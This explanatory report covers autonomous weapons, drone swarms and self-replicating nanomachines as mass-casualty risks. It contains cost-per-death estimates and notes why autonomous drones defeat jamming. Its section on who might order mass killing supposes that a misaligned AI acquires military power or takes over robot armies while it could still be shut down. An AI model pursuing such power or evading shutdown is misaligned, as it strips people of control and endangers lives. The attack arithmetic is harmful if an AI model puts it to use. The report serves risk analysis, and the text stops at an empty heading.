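# Autonomous Weapons and Nanoscale Weapons as Mass-Casualty Risks When AI Does Most of the Work

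## The weapons, the dependence on machines and the argument that joins them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had simple ones for decades. Nanoscale weapons would be machines with working parts a few billionths of a metre across, but none has been built. Writers on catastrophic risk have argued that either kind could kill a great many people quickly. They expect the danger would be worse in an AI-dominated world, where AI systems do most economic and military work, whether people or the systems themselves are in charge. In such a world, a government could fight and produce goods without human soldiers or workers, while everyone else would rely on machine labour (work that AI systems and robots do in place of people) for food, heat and medicine.

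### Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the words above. Its directive, quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, covers a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Diplomats in Geneva have drafted a similar definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand.

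The experts adopted a final wording by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's report the following week, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, from 4 September, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so neither the designers' purpose nor the weapon's primary function makes a difference. The chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation, and personnel naming only a class of targets and leaving the weapon to decide which objects within it to attack. A weapon that makes that decision stays within the characterization.

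Many military drones fall outside all of these definitions because a remote operator picks the target and fires. Some autonomous weapons use no AI (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). With any autonomous weapon, the person who launches it may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. This weakens human control, meaning a person's ability to understand, approve and stop a machine's use of force.

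A drone swarm is a group of many uncrewed machines that coordinate with one another to reach a shared goal. Swarming and autonomy are separate properties. A human commander could approve every strike by a swarm, and ten thousand autonomous drones are not a swarm unless they coordinate.

### Nanomachines and molecular manufacturing

A nanomachine is a working device whose parts measure billionths of a metre, though the whole device can be much larger. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes hypothetical bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter. Building them would require molecular manufacturing, a proposed method of making products by guiding reactive molecules into place. Some authors call this atomically precise manufacturing, and in older literature the machine that would guide the molecules is called an "assembler".

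A self-replicating machine makes complete copies of itself from materials around it. In the grey goo scenario, self-replicating nanomachines consume living matter across the Earth. Molecular manufacturing would not have to lead to this outcome. Bostrom lists several precautions against accidents, and the simplest is to build nanomachines that cannot copy themselves. A factory with molecular tools might still produce conventional weapons cheaply and in bulk, so the manufacturing method and the runaway replicator are separate concerns, based on different evidence.

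### How many deaths

In this report, a mass-casualty attack is one that kills at least a thousand people, a threshold used as a working convention. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, define such a catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several world regions within minutes to several years.

Maas and colleagues had to choose a number because the best-known earlier definition of a global catastrophe left a gap. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had written that a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, would. Researchers studying most other catastrophic risks can ignore this gap because the events they have in mind would kill hundreds of millions. But plausible military AI disasters may kill hundreds of thousands of people, or a few million,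 so Maas and colleagues set a threshold within the gap and conceded that any such threshold is open to dispute.

Turchin and Denkenberger set an even higher threshold in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, where only human extinction or the end of civilization counts as a global catastrophe. They think small killer drones are unlikely to cause one. Maas and colleagues make the much stronger claim that drone swarms are unlikely to kill even a million people in the near term.

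A government that killed two million of its own citizens would pass the threshold of a million deaths, but this would not count as a global catastrophe because all the deaths would be in one country. Bostrom classes genocide as "local" and "terminal" because it does not affect humanity as a whole but destroys its victims beyond recovery. A ruler with a machine army might well turn it on the home population first, so the lower threshold of a million deaths is needed to include some of the worst cases.

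### Where the worry came from

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to molecular manufacturing. Most of the book is hopeful, describing cheap goods and cures for nearly every disease. In a long section on dangers, however, Drexler wrote that tough artificial bacteria could out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Later authors tried to quantify this claim.

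Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a general audience in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He recalled that Drexler's book had left him feeling calm when he first read it, and that physicists had then persuaded him that the technology might never work. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy then reread the book and was dismayed at how much of its section on dangers he had forgotten.

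Joy's argument starts from the possibility that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could self-replicate. One replicator can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that the new technologies would require knowledge but no large facilities or scarce ingredients, so individuals and small groups could do what only states had done before. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large. He thought companies seeking profit would develop the new technologies faster than anyone could weigh the dangers.

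The access claim fits replicators much better than drones, because somebody has to manufacture each drone, with motors, batteries and explosives. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. His prediction of a robot with human-level intelligence by 2030 now seems more plausible than that one did.

The same essay quotes a long passage on dependence from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, and he describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions, because machine decisions turn out better, until the system is too complex for anyone to run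 by hand. People could not then switch the machines off, since "turning them off would amount to suicide." In the second, a small elite keeps control. It no longer needs other people's work, the mass of people become a useless burden to it, and if it is ruthless it may exterminate them.

This argument is a chain of conditionals. Kaczynski gives no reason to think an elite would be ruthless, and he describes gentler outcomes alongside the massacre. In these, the elite persuades people to have fewer children or looks after them like domestic animals. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to price humans out of land and energy in a completely free market, but thought governments could tax those industries and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while." The passage does raise the question of what protects people whose labour nobody needs.

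The short film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, brought autonomous weapons to public notice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. All the drones in the film are computer-generated. In the opening scene, an executive on stage presents a palm-sized drone that carries a face-recognition system and an explosive charge, and the drone kills a mannequin. Business Insider quotes him telling the audience that "Nuclear is obsolete" and that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* concentrates on what happens after the drones get into the wrong hands, when swarms of them hunt down political activists and US lawmakers.

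Russell explained the point of the film in an interview with Crowder (2017). He was worried about how many weapons an attacker could use. A senior Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer of the *Terminator* films, but that had never been his concern. He argued that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still better at the job, but that an attack with tens of thousands is possible only with autonomy because the attacker cannot find enough pilots. Once machines make the decision to kill, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same step as often as the hardware allows.

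Russell judged that building such a weapon required no research breakthrough and that a wartime crash programme would take less than two years. Other specialists disputed the film's realism within weeks, but Russell's argument does not depend on the film's details. He argued that killing has always taken people's time and that autonomy removes that limit.

### Three ways the order could arise

The most familiar possibility is Kaczynski's ruthless elite: a dictator, a junta or a small group of owners who command the machines and direct them at an enemy population or at their own. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a regime could use killer drones to suppress dissent, perhaps globally, which might require threatening mass killing more often than carrying it out.

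A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could also give the order. In Bostrom's example, the makers of a superintelligent system ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked, though not out of hatred. Turchin and Denkenberger think the more dangerous period comes earlier, while such a system is only somewhat more capable than people and its owners or a rival system could still shut it down. Almost any goal would then give it a reason to acquire military power.

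Mass killing could also happen without anyone intending it, through war, error or hijacking. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a mistaken command to a robotic army, a computer virus that takes over armed machines, and an arms race in drone swarms that ends in an accidental war. They see fewer barriers to escalation with drones than with nuclear weapons, partly because a state could use drones anonymously. Bostrom similarly argues that if nanotechnology lets two rivals each gain by arming faster and by striking first, a crisis between them may end in a war neither planned.

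These routes overlap. A ruler might act on an AI system's bad advice, and thieves might steal a weapon that a government built for deterrence. Bostrom rates malicious misuse of nanotechnology as a bigger danger than accidents, but he warns that military use can blur the distinction, as it did with nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

### Dependence and the five questions

Rulers today depend on human workers and soldiers, and an AI system might depend on people to keep its power stations and chip factories running. Either would lose that labour by killing the people who provide it, but this restraint weakens as machines become able to do the work. Meanwhile, people are coming to depend on machines. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that power generation, transport and food production could once carry on without computers and increasingly cannot. This makes it harder to shut down a hostile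 system without harming people, and it means that an attack, or the response to one, could go on killing through hunger and cold.

Five questions follow, and each calls for its own sort of evidence.

1. Can the machines kill at scale? For drones there are calculations, and a battlefield record against which to check them, though Anews cautions that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack. For nanomachines there are only calculations.

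2. Can anyone build enough of them? Prices and factory output bear on drones. Maas and colleagues rest their doubts about swarms largely here, because production limits and costs leave swarms uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. For nanomachines, the laboratory record has to show first whether anyone can build even one.

3. Who or what would order it? History offers cases of rulers who came to need fewer soldiers or workers, and economics bears on whether the owners of machines would still gain from human labour. Nobody has a past case of a misaligned AI with an army, which leaves scenarios and expert forecasts.

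4. What would stop it? Possible answers include defences, people who refuse or intervene, and treaties. Russell said in 2017 that he knew of no effective defence against very large swarms. Combat since then, war games and the record of arms control all bear on whether that still holds.

5. Could survivors live without machine labour? This is mostly a matter for economics, together with what engineers know about how food, power and medicine reach people.

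The steps are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities could considerably understate the risk. Cheap machine labour would make the weapons easier to build in quantity, reduce a ruler's need for the people they might kill, and replace human soldiers who could refuse an order. A world that moves far towards AI dominance therefore makes several steps more likely to go badly at once. If the first four steps each had an even chance of going badly, and were independent, all four would do so one time in sixteen, but the true figure could be well above that.

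## Calculations of how many people drone swarms could kill

Nobody has yet used a drone swarm to kill civilians on a large scale, so estimates of how many people one could kill rest on assumptions about prices, reliability and defences. The fullest calculation is in Turchin's 2018 paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, which estimates how many drones it would take to kill everyone on Earth and what they would cost.

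### A drone for every person

Turchin rounded the world's population up to ten billion (it is a little over eight billion) and assumed that each drone destroys itself in killing one person, so an attacker would need ten billion drones. Small drones with a camera sold online for about $30 at the time, which puts the cost of the drones alone at $300 billion. This simple version of the model leaves out defences, the attacker's motives and delivery. Turchin expected delivery to cost more than the drones because small drones have a very short range.

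The largest military projects of the day, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines, cost over $100 billion across several years, so he took $100 billion as a safe upper limit on what a superpower might pay. That allows $10 for each of ten billion drones, a third of the online price.

Turchin expected mass production to lower the cost of drones. Using a standard cost calculator, he estimated that a thousandfold rise in output would cut the unit cost sevenfold. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so each doubling lowers the cost by roughly 18 percent. He started from a bulk price of a little under $10 and arrived at about $1.30 per drone. At that price, $100 billion would buy more than 75 billion drones.

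These calculations assume that every drone kills someone. If only one in five does, the attacker needs 50 billion drones and the total cost rises fivefold. Drone prices vary by far more than a factor of five. In *The Future of Drone Warfare*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the acting head of a Ukrainian drone school, who said that an armed first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through goggles, costs up to $400. The table gives the cost of the drones without delivery.

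| Price per drone | Every drone kills one person | One drone in five does |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 (Turchin's mass-production price) | $13 billion | $65 billion |
| $10 (the most his budget allows) | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| $30 (small camera drone, 2018) | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $400 (armed drone in Ukraine) | $4 trillion | $20 trillion |

The price per drone matters most, since the attack's cost rises about 300-fold from the top row to the bottom row, but only fivefold between the two columns. At $1.30 per drone, the attack stays within Turchin's budget as long as at least 13 percent of the drones succeed. At $30, it exceeds the budget even if every drone succeeds.

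The $1.30 figure is also the weakest number in the model. Turchin derived it from the price of a consumer gadget that has no weapon and cannot find a person by itself. He also relied on a forecast of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put 2020 sales at around five million. At that rate, ten billion drones would take two thousand years to sell. If the starting price is $400 and costs fall 18 percent with each doubling of output, the price reaches $10 only after about 19 doublings, when output has grown roughly 500,000 times. A machine meant only for unprotected people might start out cheaper than Ukraine's drones, which have to be able to destroy vehicles, but the $400 does not cover full autonomy.

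Machine labour could lower the price in ways this curve does not capture. Turchin mentions robotic factories and factories that build parts of other factories. He also mentions automated design, because he thinks human programmers and designers account for most engineering costs. An AI-dominated world might have all of these, but batteries, motors and raw materials would still cost money, and nobody has calculated how low the price could go.

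### Turchin's conditions and his 1 percent

Turchin did not conclude that drones are likely to wipe out humanity. He took the common objections and turned each into a condition that would have to hold:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1. (His abstract gives only the lower figure.)
- Drones can cover more than a thousand kilometres.
- They outnumber the people they attack and can get past defences.
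- Governments build huge drone armies, probably during an arms race or a world war, and an order, an error or a cyberattack turns them on civilians.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, cheap robots can steer themselves, since otherwise it would come before anyone had built the swarms.

He put the chance that such a chain of events would end in human extinction at about 1 percent. This was a considered guess, not derived from his model, and he gave no time period. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war in which the combatants also used nuclear and biological weapons, but he did not estimate how likely that was.

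AI has advanced so quickly since 2018 that the delay in the last condition now looks unlikely. But the danger probably doesn't depend on a delay. Turchin suggests that an early superhuman system might have no time to invent its own weapons and would take over existing military robots instead. He adds that once a robotic army is ready, the program that turns it against people could be very simple. If he is right, early superintelligence would be another way a drone army could end up attacking humanity.

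### A million deaths

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute estimated that a single city-sized drone attack killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He thought near-future technology and mass production could lower the price of a small lethal drone to $100. He doubled this to cover delivery and assumed that half the drones would succeed, which gives $400 per death.

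That is roughly what a nuclear weapon costs. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead and $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. These prices exclude development. Nuclear states have spent billions on it, and Aguirre expects it to be far cheaper for drones.

Aguirre's inputs are favorable to the attacker. If each drone costs $400, one in five succeeds and delivery again doubles the cost, the cost per death rises tenfold to $4,000. Killing a thousand people would then cost $4 million, and killing a million would cost $4 billion. Many governments could afford either, so cost is a much weaker barrier to killing a million people than to causing human extinction with drones.

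Maas and colleagues write in their chapter that swarms might look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so", a milder judgment than the word "uncompetitive" in their abstract suggests. They add that a state might still prefer swarms because they do not require closely controlled materials such as plutonium.

Maas and colleagues' argument from production is weaker now than when they made it. They relied on a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine and Russia now build millions of small attack drones. Civilian sales had already reached five million consumer drones in 2020, as many as an attacker would need to kill a million people if one drone in five killed someone. Maas and colleagues accept that such an attack could become feasible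 if commercial supply chains all switched to weapons. They also expected the smallest drones, which would be the easiest to build in vast numbers, to be too weak to do much more than reconnaissance.

In all these calculations, deaths are proportional to the number of drones. That is reasonable for a small attack on a crowd, but much less so for an attack on a whole country. The first victims would be the people easiest to find. Survivors would stay indoors and the authorities would respond, so each further death would probably take more drones than the last. The cost of a million deaths could therefore be well above $4 billion, but there are no data for estimating how far above.

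Maas and colleagues also make an argument that has aged better, that a major power that wanted to kill a million foreigners already has weapons that would do it and would gain little from a swarm. The argument is weaker for a ruler who wants to kill people at home, because nuclear weapons would destroy the ruler's own cities. Russell (2022) points out that a swarm would leave no radioactive crater and would not ruin valuable property. Like Turchin and Denkenberger, he expects drone conflicts to escalate more easily than nuclear ones, growing smoothly from ten casualties to a hundred thousand. Maas and colleagues list internal repression and genocide as cases that need more research. In those cases the alternative to a swarm is an army or a police force, and a ruler may care more about whether the soldiers or police would obey than about the cost per death.

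### How much autonomy mass killing needs

People still pilot most of the small drones in Ukraine, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and at most leave the final approach to software. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, argued in July that this does not suggest autonomous mass killing is a long way off.

Choussat argues that armies keep human pilots because battlefields are difficult. A drone there has to tell enemy soldiers from friendly ones, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of an armoured vehicle. A drone meant to kill civilians indiscriminately would only have to recognize a human being and reach that person. He therefore expects drones to be capable of massacre well before they can replace pilots at the front. He thinks ethics and the lack of a military use hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

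Russell had also judged that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time meets military standards, whereas a self-driving car has to be almost perfect. He added that anyone worried about failure could send three weapons. That would cost three times as much, but if each fails independently one time in five, all three fail less than one time in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The failures may not be independent, though, since a defence that stops one drone may well stop two more of the same model.

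Choussat's claim about autonomy is more convincing than his claim about price. He reports that a module that lets a drone finish its attack after losing contact costs about $500, and that researchers have demonstrated indoor mapping and tracking of people on hardware worth a few hundred dollars. But he expects a complete, fully autonomous system to cost thousands of dollars, now or within a few years, far more than the $100 per drone in Aguirre's calculation. At $2,000 each, the five million drones needed to kill a million people would cost $10 billion before delivery. He also doesn't say whether cheap swarms will arrive in five, ten or fifteen years.

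His argument also weakens a common reason for scepticism, which is that coordinating many machines is hard. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, expected true swarms to arrive eventually but not soon. But an indiscriminate attack might need much less coordination than a battle does, so slow progress on swarming is only limited reassurance.

A reader who replied to Choussat's essay on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, objected that terrorists could do more harm with less effort by much simpler means, and that the realistic use for drones is assassination. This objection is persuasive for small groups, which seldom choose the most complicated method available. It is less persuasive for very large attacks, because the simpler methods mostly need more attackers to kill more people. Governments already have other means of mass killing, and Choussat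 agrees that most have little reason to develop indiscriminate drones. He worries that this could change as costs fall, particularly for states that want a deterrent or a weapon to give to terrorist proxies.

### Attack and defence

The best-known argument about defences followed the release of the film *Slaughterbots* in 2017. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied within weeks in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) and called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed and that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He rejected four other assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that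 governments cannot keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied early in 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts from their reply. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, was already in mass production, though each one still needed an operator. They expected production to rise sharply once autonomy removed that need, and thought such drones would probably become cheaper than AK-47 rifles. They estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, could buy millions of them if a black market existed.

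They compared defence against drones with Britain's defence against the Blitz, the German bombing of its cities in 1940 and 1941. Few governments have had a stronger motive to find a defence, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective. The example shows that a capable state can fail for months to stop an air attack, but it is less useful for estimating deaths. The Blitz killed a little over 40,000 civilians, about one for each sortie, although nearly all the bombers got through and each carried far more explosive than a small drone can. Turchin's model treats getting past defences and killing large numbers of people as a single problem, when they are separate.

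By 2019 the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said mass production was the remaining barrier and did not think any treaty could stop people from making small numbers of drones. In the same article, Scharre listed jamming, microwaves, nets, interceptor drones and bullets as defences, and expected investment in defences to grow with the threat. Weaver, in Lawfare, thought these weapons would be easy to mass-produce and urged governments to start spending on defences early.

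The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both positions. Governments mass-produce small lethal drones, as Russell and his colleagues predicted, but for use against soldiers and equipment. Defences work, as Scharre predicted, and Choussat reports that three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. The drones that get through still cause most of the casualties. Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up better than his doubts about governments, since no terrorist group is known to have launched an attack near the scale shown in the film.

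Much of the success of drone defences so far comes from jamming, which is relatively cheap and can cover a wide area. Jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot or to satellite navigation, and a drone that makes its own decisions on board needs neither. Wartime interception rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the same defences would work against autonomous weapons.

The alternatives to jamming cover less ground or cost more. Nets are cheap, and Ukraine has hung them over miles of road, but they protect only what lies beneath them. Guns have a short range, and lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight. Microwave and electromagnetic weapons can disable many drones at once, but Choussat notes that buildings block much of the effect. Interceptor missiles can cost many times more than their targets. The United States has spent millions of dollars shooting down Iranian Shahed drones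 priced in the tens of thousands. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack with an even larger gap, in which 117 drones worth an estimated $35,000 in total may have destroyed $7 billion of Russian aircraft.

Cost ratios like these probably exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because armies adapt. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a newer Ukrainian experiment that uses spinning razor wire to try to cut the fibre-optic cables of drones that cannot be jammed, but adds that every countermeasure is beatable too. The attacker's more lasting advantage is that a government can protect some places very well, such as a parliament or an air base, but not everywhere, and someone who wants only to kill large numbers of people can attack wherever protection is thin. Turchin concluded that high-quality defence is possible only for a small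 group and for a short time.

Cheap machine labour would also help defenders, who could build interceptor drones in the same factories. Turchin thinks interceptors would be good at finding attackers, but that the defender would need more drones than the attacker because it would have to guard many places at once. The attacker would therefore have an advantage if costs fell equally for both sides. A defender with a much larger industrial base might still win, which suggests that the worst cases involve either a surprise attack or a very unequal distribution of machines.

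### The dispute over "weapons of mass destruction"

Russell and his colleagues call swarms weapons of mass destruction. Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on uncrewed systems and terrorism, examined that claim for a US Air Force research centre in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). He cites an earlier count of 20 definitions of the term within the US government alone. He asked what sets nuclear, biological and chemical weapons apart from ordinary ones, rather than picking one of those definitions. He found that they differ in how much harm they do, the moral objections to them and how they injure people.

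In Kallenborn's view, swarms pass the test of harm because an attacker can always add more drones, but they fail the test of method because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. He thinks the moral test depends on who chooses the targets. If a person does, a swarm is no worse than any other long-range weapon. An armed, fully autonomous swarm cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so he puts only these swarms in the same class as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects*, he added that connected drones can pass on their mistakes, so ten thousand drones could repeat one drone's error.

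Russell uses the same label for nearly the opposite reason. He is alarmed that a swarm could kill only the men of a city, or only the members of one religious group. The institute's FAQ page, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concedes that these weapons would not be indiscriminate in the way nuclear weapons are, and offers "scalable weapons of mass killing" as another name. Better recognition software would undermine Kallenborn's argument, which he limits to the near term, and strengthen Russell's.

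Aguirre avoids the problem by defining a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths with very little supporting organization. This definition best fits the worry about an AI-dominated world because it identifies the weapons that a ruler could use without an army's consent or an AI system could use without human followers.

Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction could have practical effects. Kallenborn notes that some treaties restrict such weapons without defining them, and that the public reacts strongly to them. In a 2012 poll, 17 percent of Americans thought the United States should get involved militarily in Syria, but 63 percent would have supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. But that reaction reflects a century of revulsion at poison gas, and people would not necessarily react the same way to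 drones just because the label changed.

Although Kallenborn thinks swarms could kill a great many people, he considers them a poor deterrent. A deterrent has to be reliable, because an enemy who doubts that the weapon will get through has less reason to back down. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems already on the market, and ordinary guns and nets also work against some drones. By contrast, people can do little against a nuclear explosion except shelter in a very strong bunker. A large swarm is also noisy and easy to see, which gives the target time to respond.

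Choussat disagrees, but he is writing about different countries. He accepts that swarms would add little for states that already have nuclear weapons. A state without them could turn to chemical weapons, which are hard to spread over a whole city, or biological weapons, which could spread back to the attacker's own people. By comparison, a swarm looks precise and controllable. Both writers could be right, in which case smaller powers would have the strongest reasons to build swarms, but their threats would be the least certain to work.

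Deterrence matters less to a government whose aim is to kill people. Kallenborn rates swarms as highly effective against civilians, who have almost no protection from them, and warns that they may appeal to governments intent on genocide. A government that attacked its own population would also control the country's air defences and police, so the victims would have only the protection they could improvise.

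## Calculations of what self-replicating nanomachines could destroy

A self-replicating nanomachine would make copies of itself out of whatever it consumed, so the first one would account for nearly the whole cost of an attack, whereas an attacker has to pay for every drone in a swarm. Drexler's 1986 warning about artificial bacteria depended on this difference. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine. The published calculations are estimates of how fast the copies would multiply, what would slow them down and how much warning people would get if someone did.

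### The growth sum

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints a passage in which Drexler asks readers to picture one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium divides in good conditions, and each copy does the same. After ten hours (36 doublings) there are over 68 billion replicators, and in less than a day they weigh a ton. The bottle supplies all the materials and energy they need, which the outside world would not.

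In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made a first attempt to calculate how much of the biosphere self-replicating nanomachines could destroy. He renamed grey goo "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems. His replicator has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. He estimated that all living things together weigh 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and are about 23 percent carbon. Replicators made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms before the carbon ran out.

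In the fastest case, each new part goes to work as soon as it is complete, and the total mass M grows as

M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the time elapsed and τ is the replication time. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the growth takes 76 replication times. Freitas judged 100 seconds to be about the shortest plausible replication time, which gives 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If a copy cannot start work until it is complete, the population only doubles every 100 seconds. The same growth then takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

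The amount of living matter barely affects this time, since halving it would save only 70 seconds. The replication time matters far more. At 1,000 seconds per copy, the process would take 21 hours instead of two. Nobody has measured a replication time for such a machine, and Freitas derived his figure from Drexler's paper design for a molecular arm that performs a million operations a second. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce, and they can digest only certain foods within a narrow range of conditions. Freitas's replicator would have to digest every kind of living tissue and still copy itself about ten times faster.

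### Distance and scarce elements

The calculation also assumes that the replicators are already everywhere. Freitas assumed that drifting machines could spread no faster than ten metres a second, roughly the average wind speed. From a single starting point, they would need just under a month to cover the Earth. That time falls with the square root of the number of starting points, so he did not think distance alone would prevent a very fast conversion.

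Shortages of particular elements could slow the machines too. Freitas compared the eight elements in existing nanomachine designs with their abundance in rock and in the human body, which he used as a stand-in for living matter generally. Sulphur was the scarcest, making up between 3.65 and 7.98 percent of the designs by weight but only about 0.2 percent of the body. This shortage could make replication 19 to 41 times slower, and the larger factor would stretch the two hours to about three and a half days.

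On the same figures, all living matter contains enough sulphur for only a tenth to a quarter of the machines that its carbon could supply. This limit would protect little life, because the machines would reach it only after taking apart nearly the whole biosphere. They might also get sulphur from soil and rock, or be designed to need less of it.

### Waste heat

Freitas found a much firmer limit in the heat the machines would give off. He used Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of carbon-rich product would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. Enough machines working at once would warm the surface of the planet, and machines that worked too fast would boil or burn the material they were consuming.

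To stay at a steady temperature, the Earth has to radiate away both the sunlight it absorbs and the machines' heat. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. Freitas used this to find the shortest time in which the replicators could complete their last doubling without pushing the average temperature above T:

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

E is the heat in joules that the last doubling releases. The first term in the denominator is the power that the Earth's surface radiates and the second is the sunlight, both in watts. The model leaves out greenhouse gases and puts the Earth at 281 kelvin, or about 8 °C, without any replicators. Here is the row of Freitas's table for 285 kelvin, which is 4 °C warmer, with his seconds converted to hours, days and months.

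| Heat released per kilogram | 0.1 MJ | 1 MJ | 10 MJ | 100 MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest last doubling at 285 kelvin | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |

Freitas's best-known result, from the last column, is that ecophagy slow enough to add only about 4 °C to global warming would take about 20 months to finish.

The 20-month figure appears to cover only the last doubling. Freitas explains elsewhere in the paper that once heat limits the speed of replication, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. The earlier heat-limited doublings combined then take about as long as the last one, so the whole phase lasts about twice as long as the table shows. He applies this rule to an example at 300 kelvin, where a last doubling of 10 million seconds gives a total of 20 million, or about seven months. By the same rule, the 20 months would become a little over three years.

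But doubling the figure may count some of the heat twice. At 285 kelvin the Earth can shed about 10¹⁶ watts beyond what the sun supplies. Over 19 months that is 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter. If that is the heat from the entire conversion, Freitas has already assigned all of it to the last doubling, and the whole process would take about 19 months. Drexler's estimate, however, was for each kilogram of finished product, and the machines would weigh only 23 percent as much as the living matter they replaced. Counting the heat that way reduces the total to about four and a half months. Freitas's method therefore supports anything from four and a half months to three years, depending on how his energy figure is read.

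The energy figure is uncertain. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory release only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, a thousandth of that figure, which would cut the 19 months to 14 hours. Freitas replied that no known design came close. Plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and he doubted that early nanomachines could do much better than enzymes that had evolved over billions of years.

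Replicators could also cause more than 4 °C of warming. Freitas chose that figure because climate scientists would notice it at once, so it describes a population whose replication somebody has deliberately limited. Unrestrained replicators would go on heating their surroundings, and at an average of 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, the last doubling takes about 12 days. The heat limit determines how long converting the whole biosphere would take. Freitas did not estimate deaths, but nearly everyone would die long before the conversion finished, from heat or from the loss of crops.

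### Detection and defence

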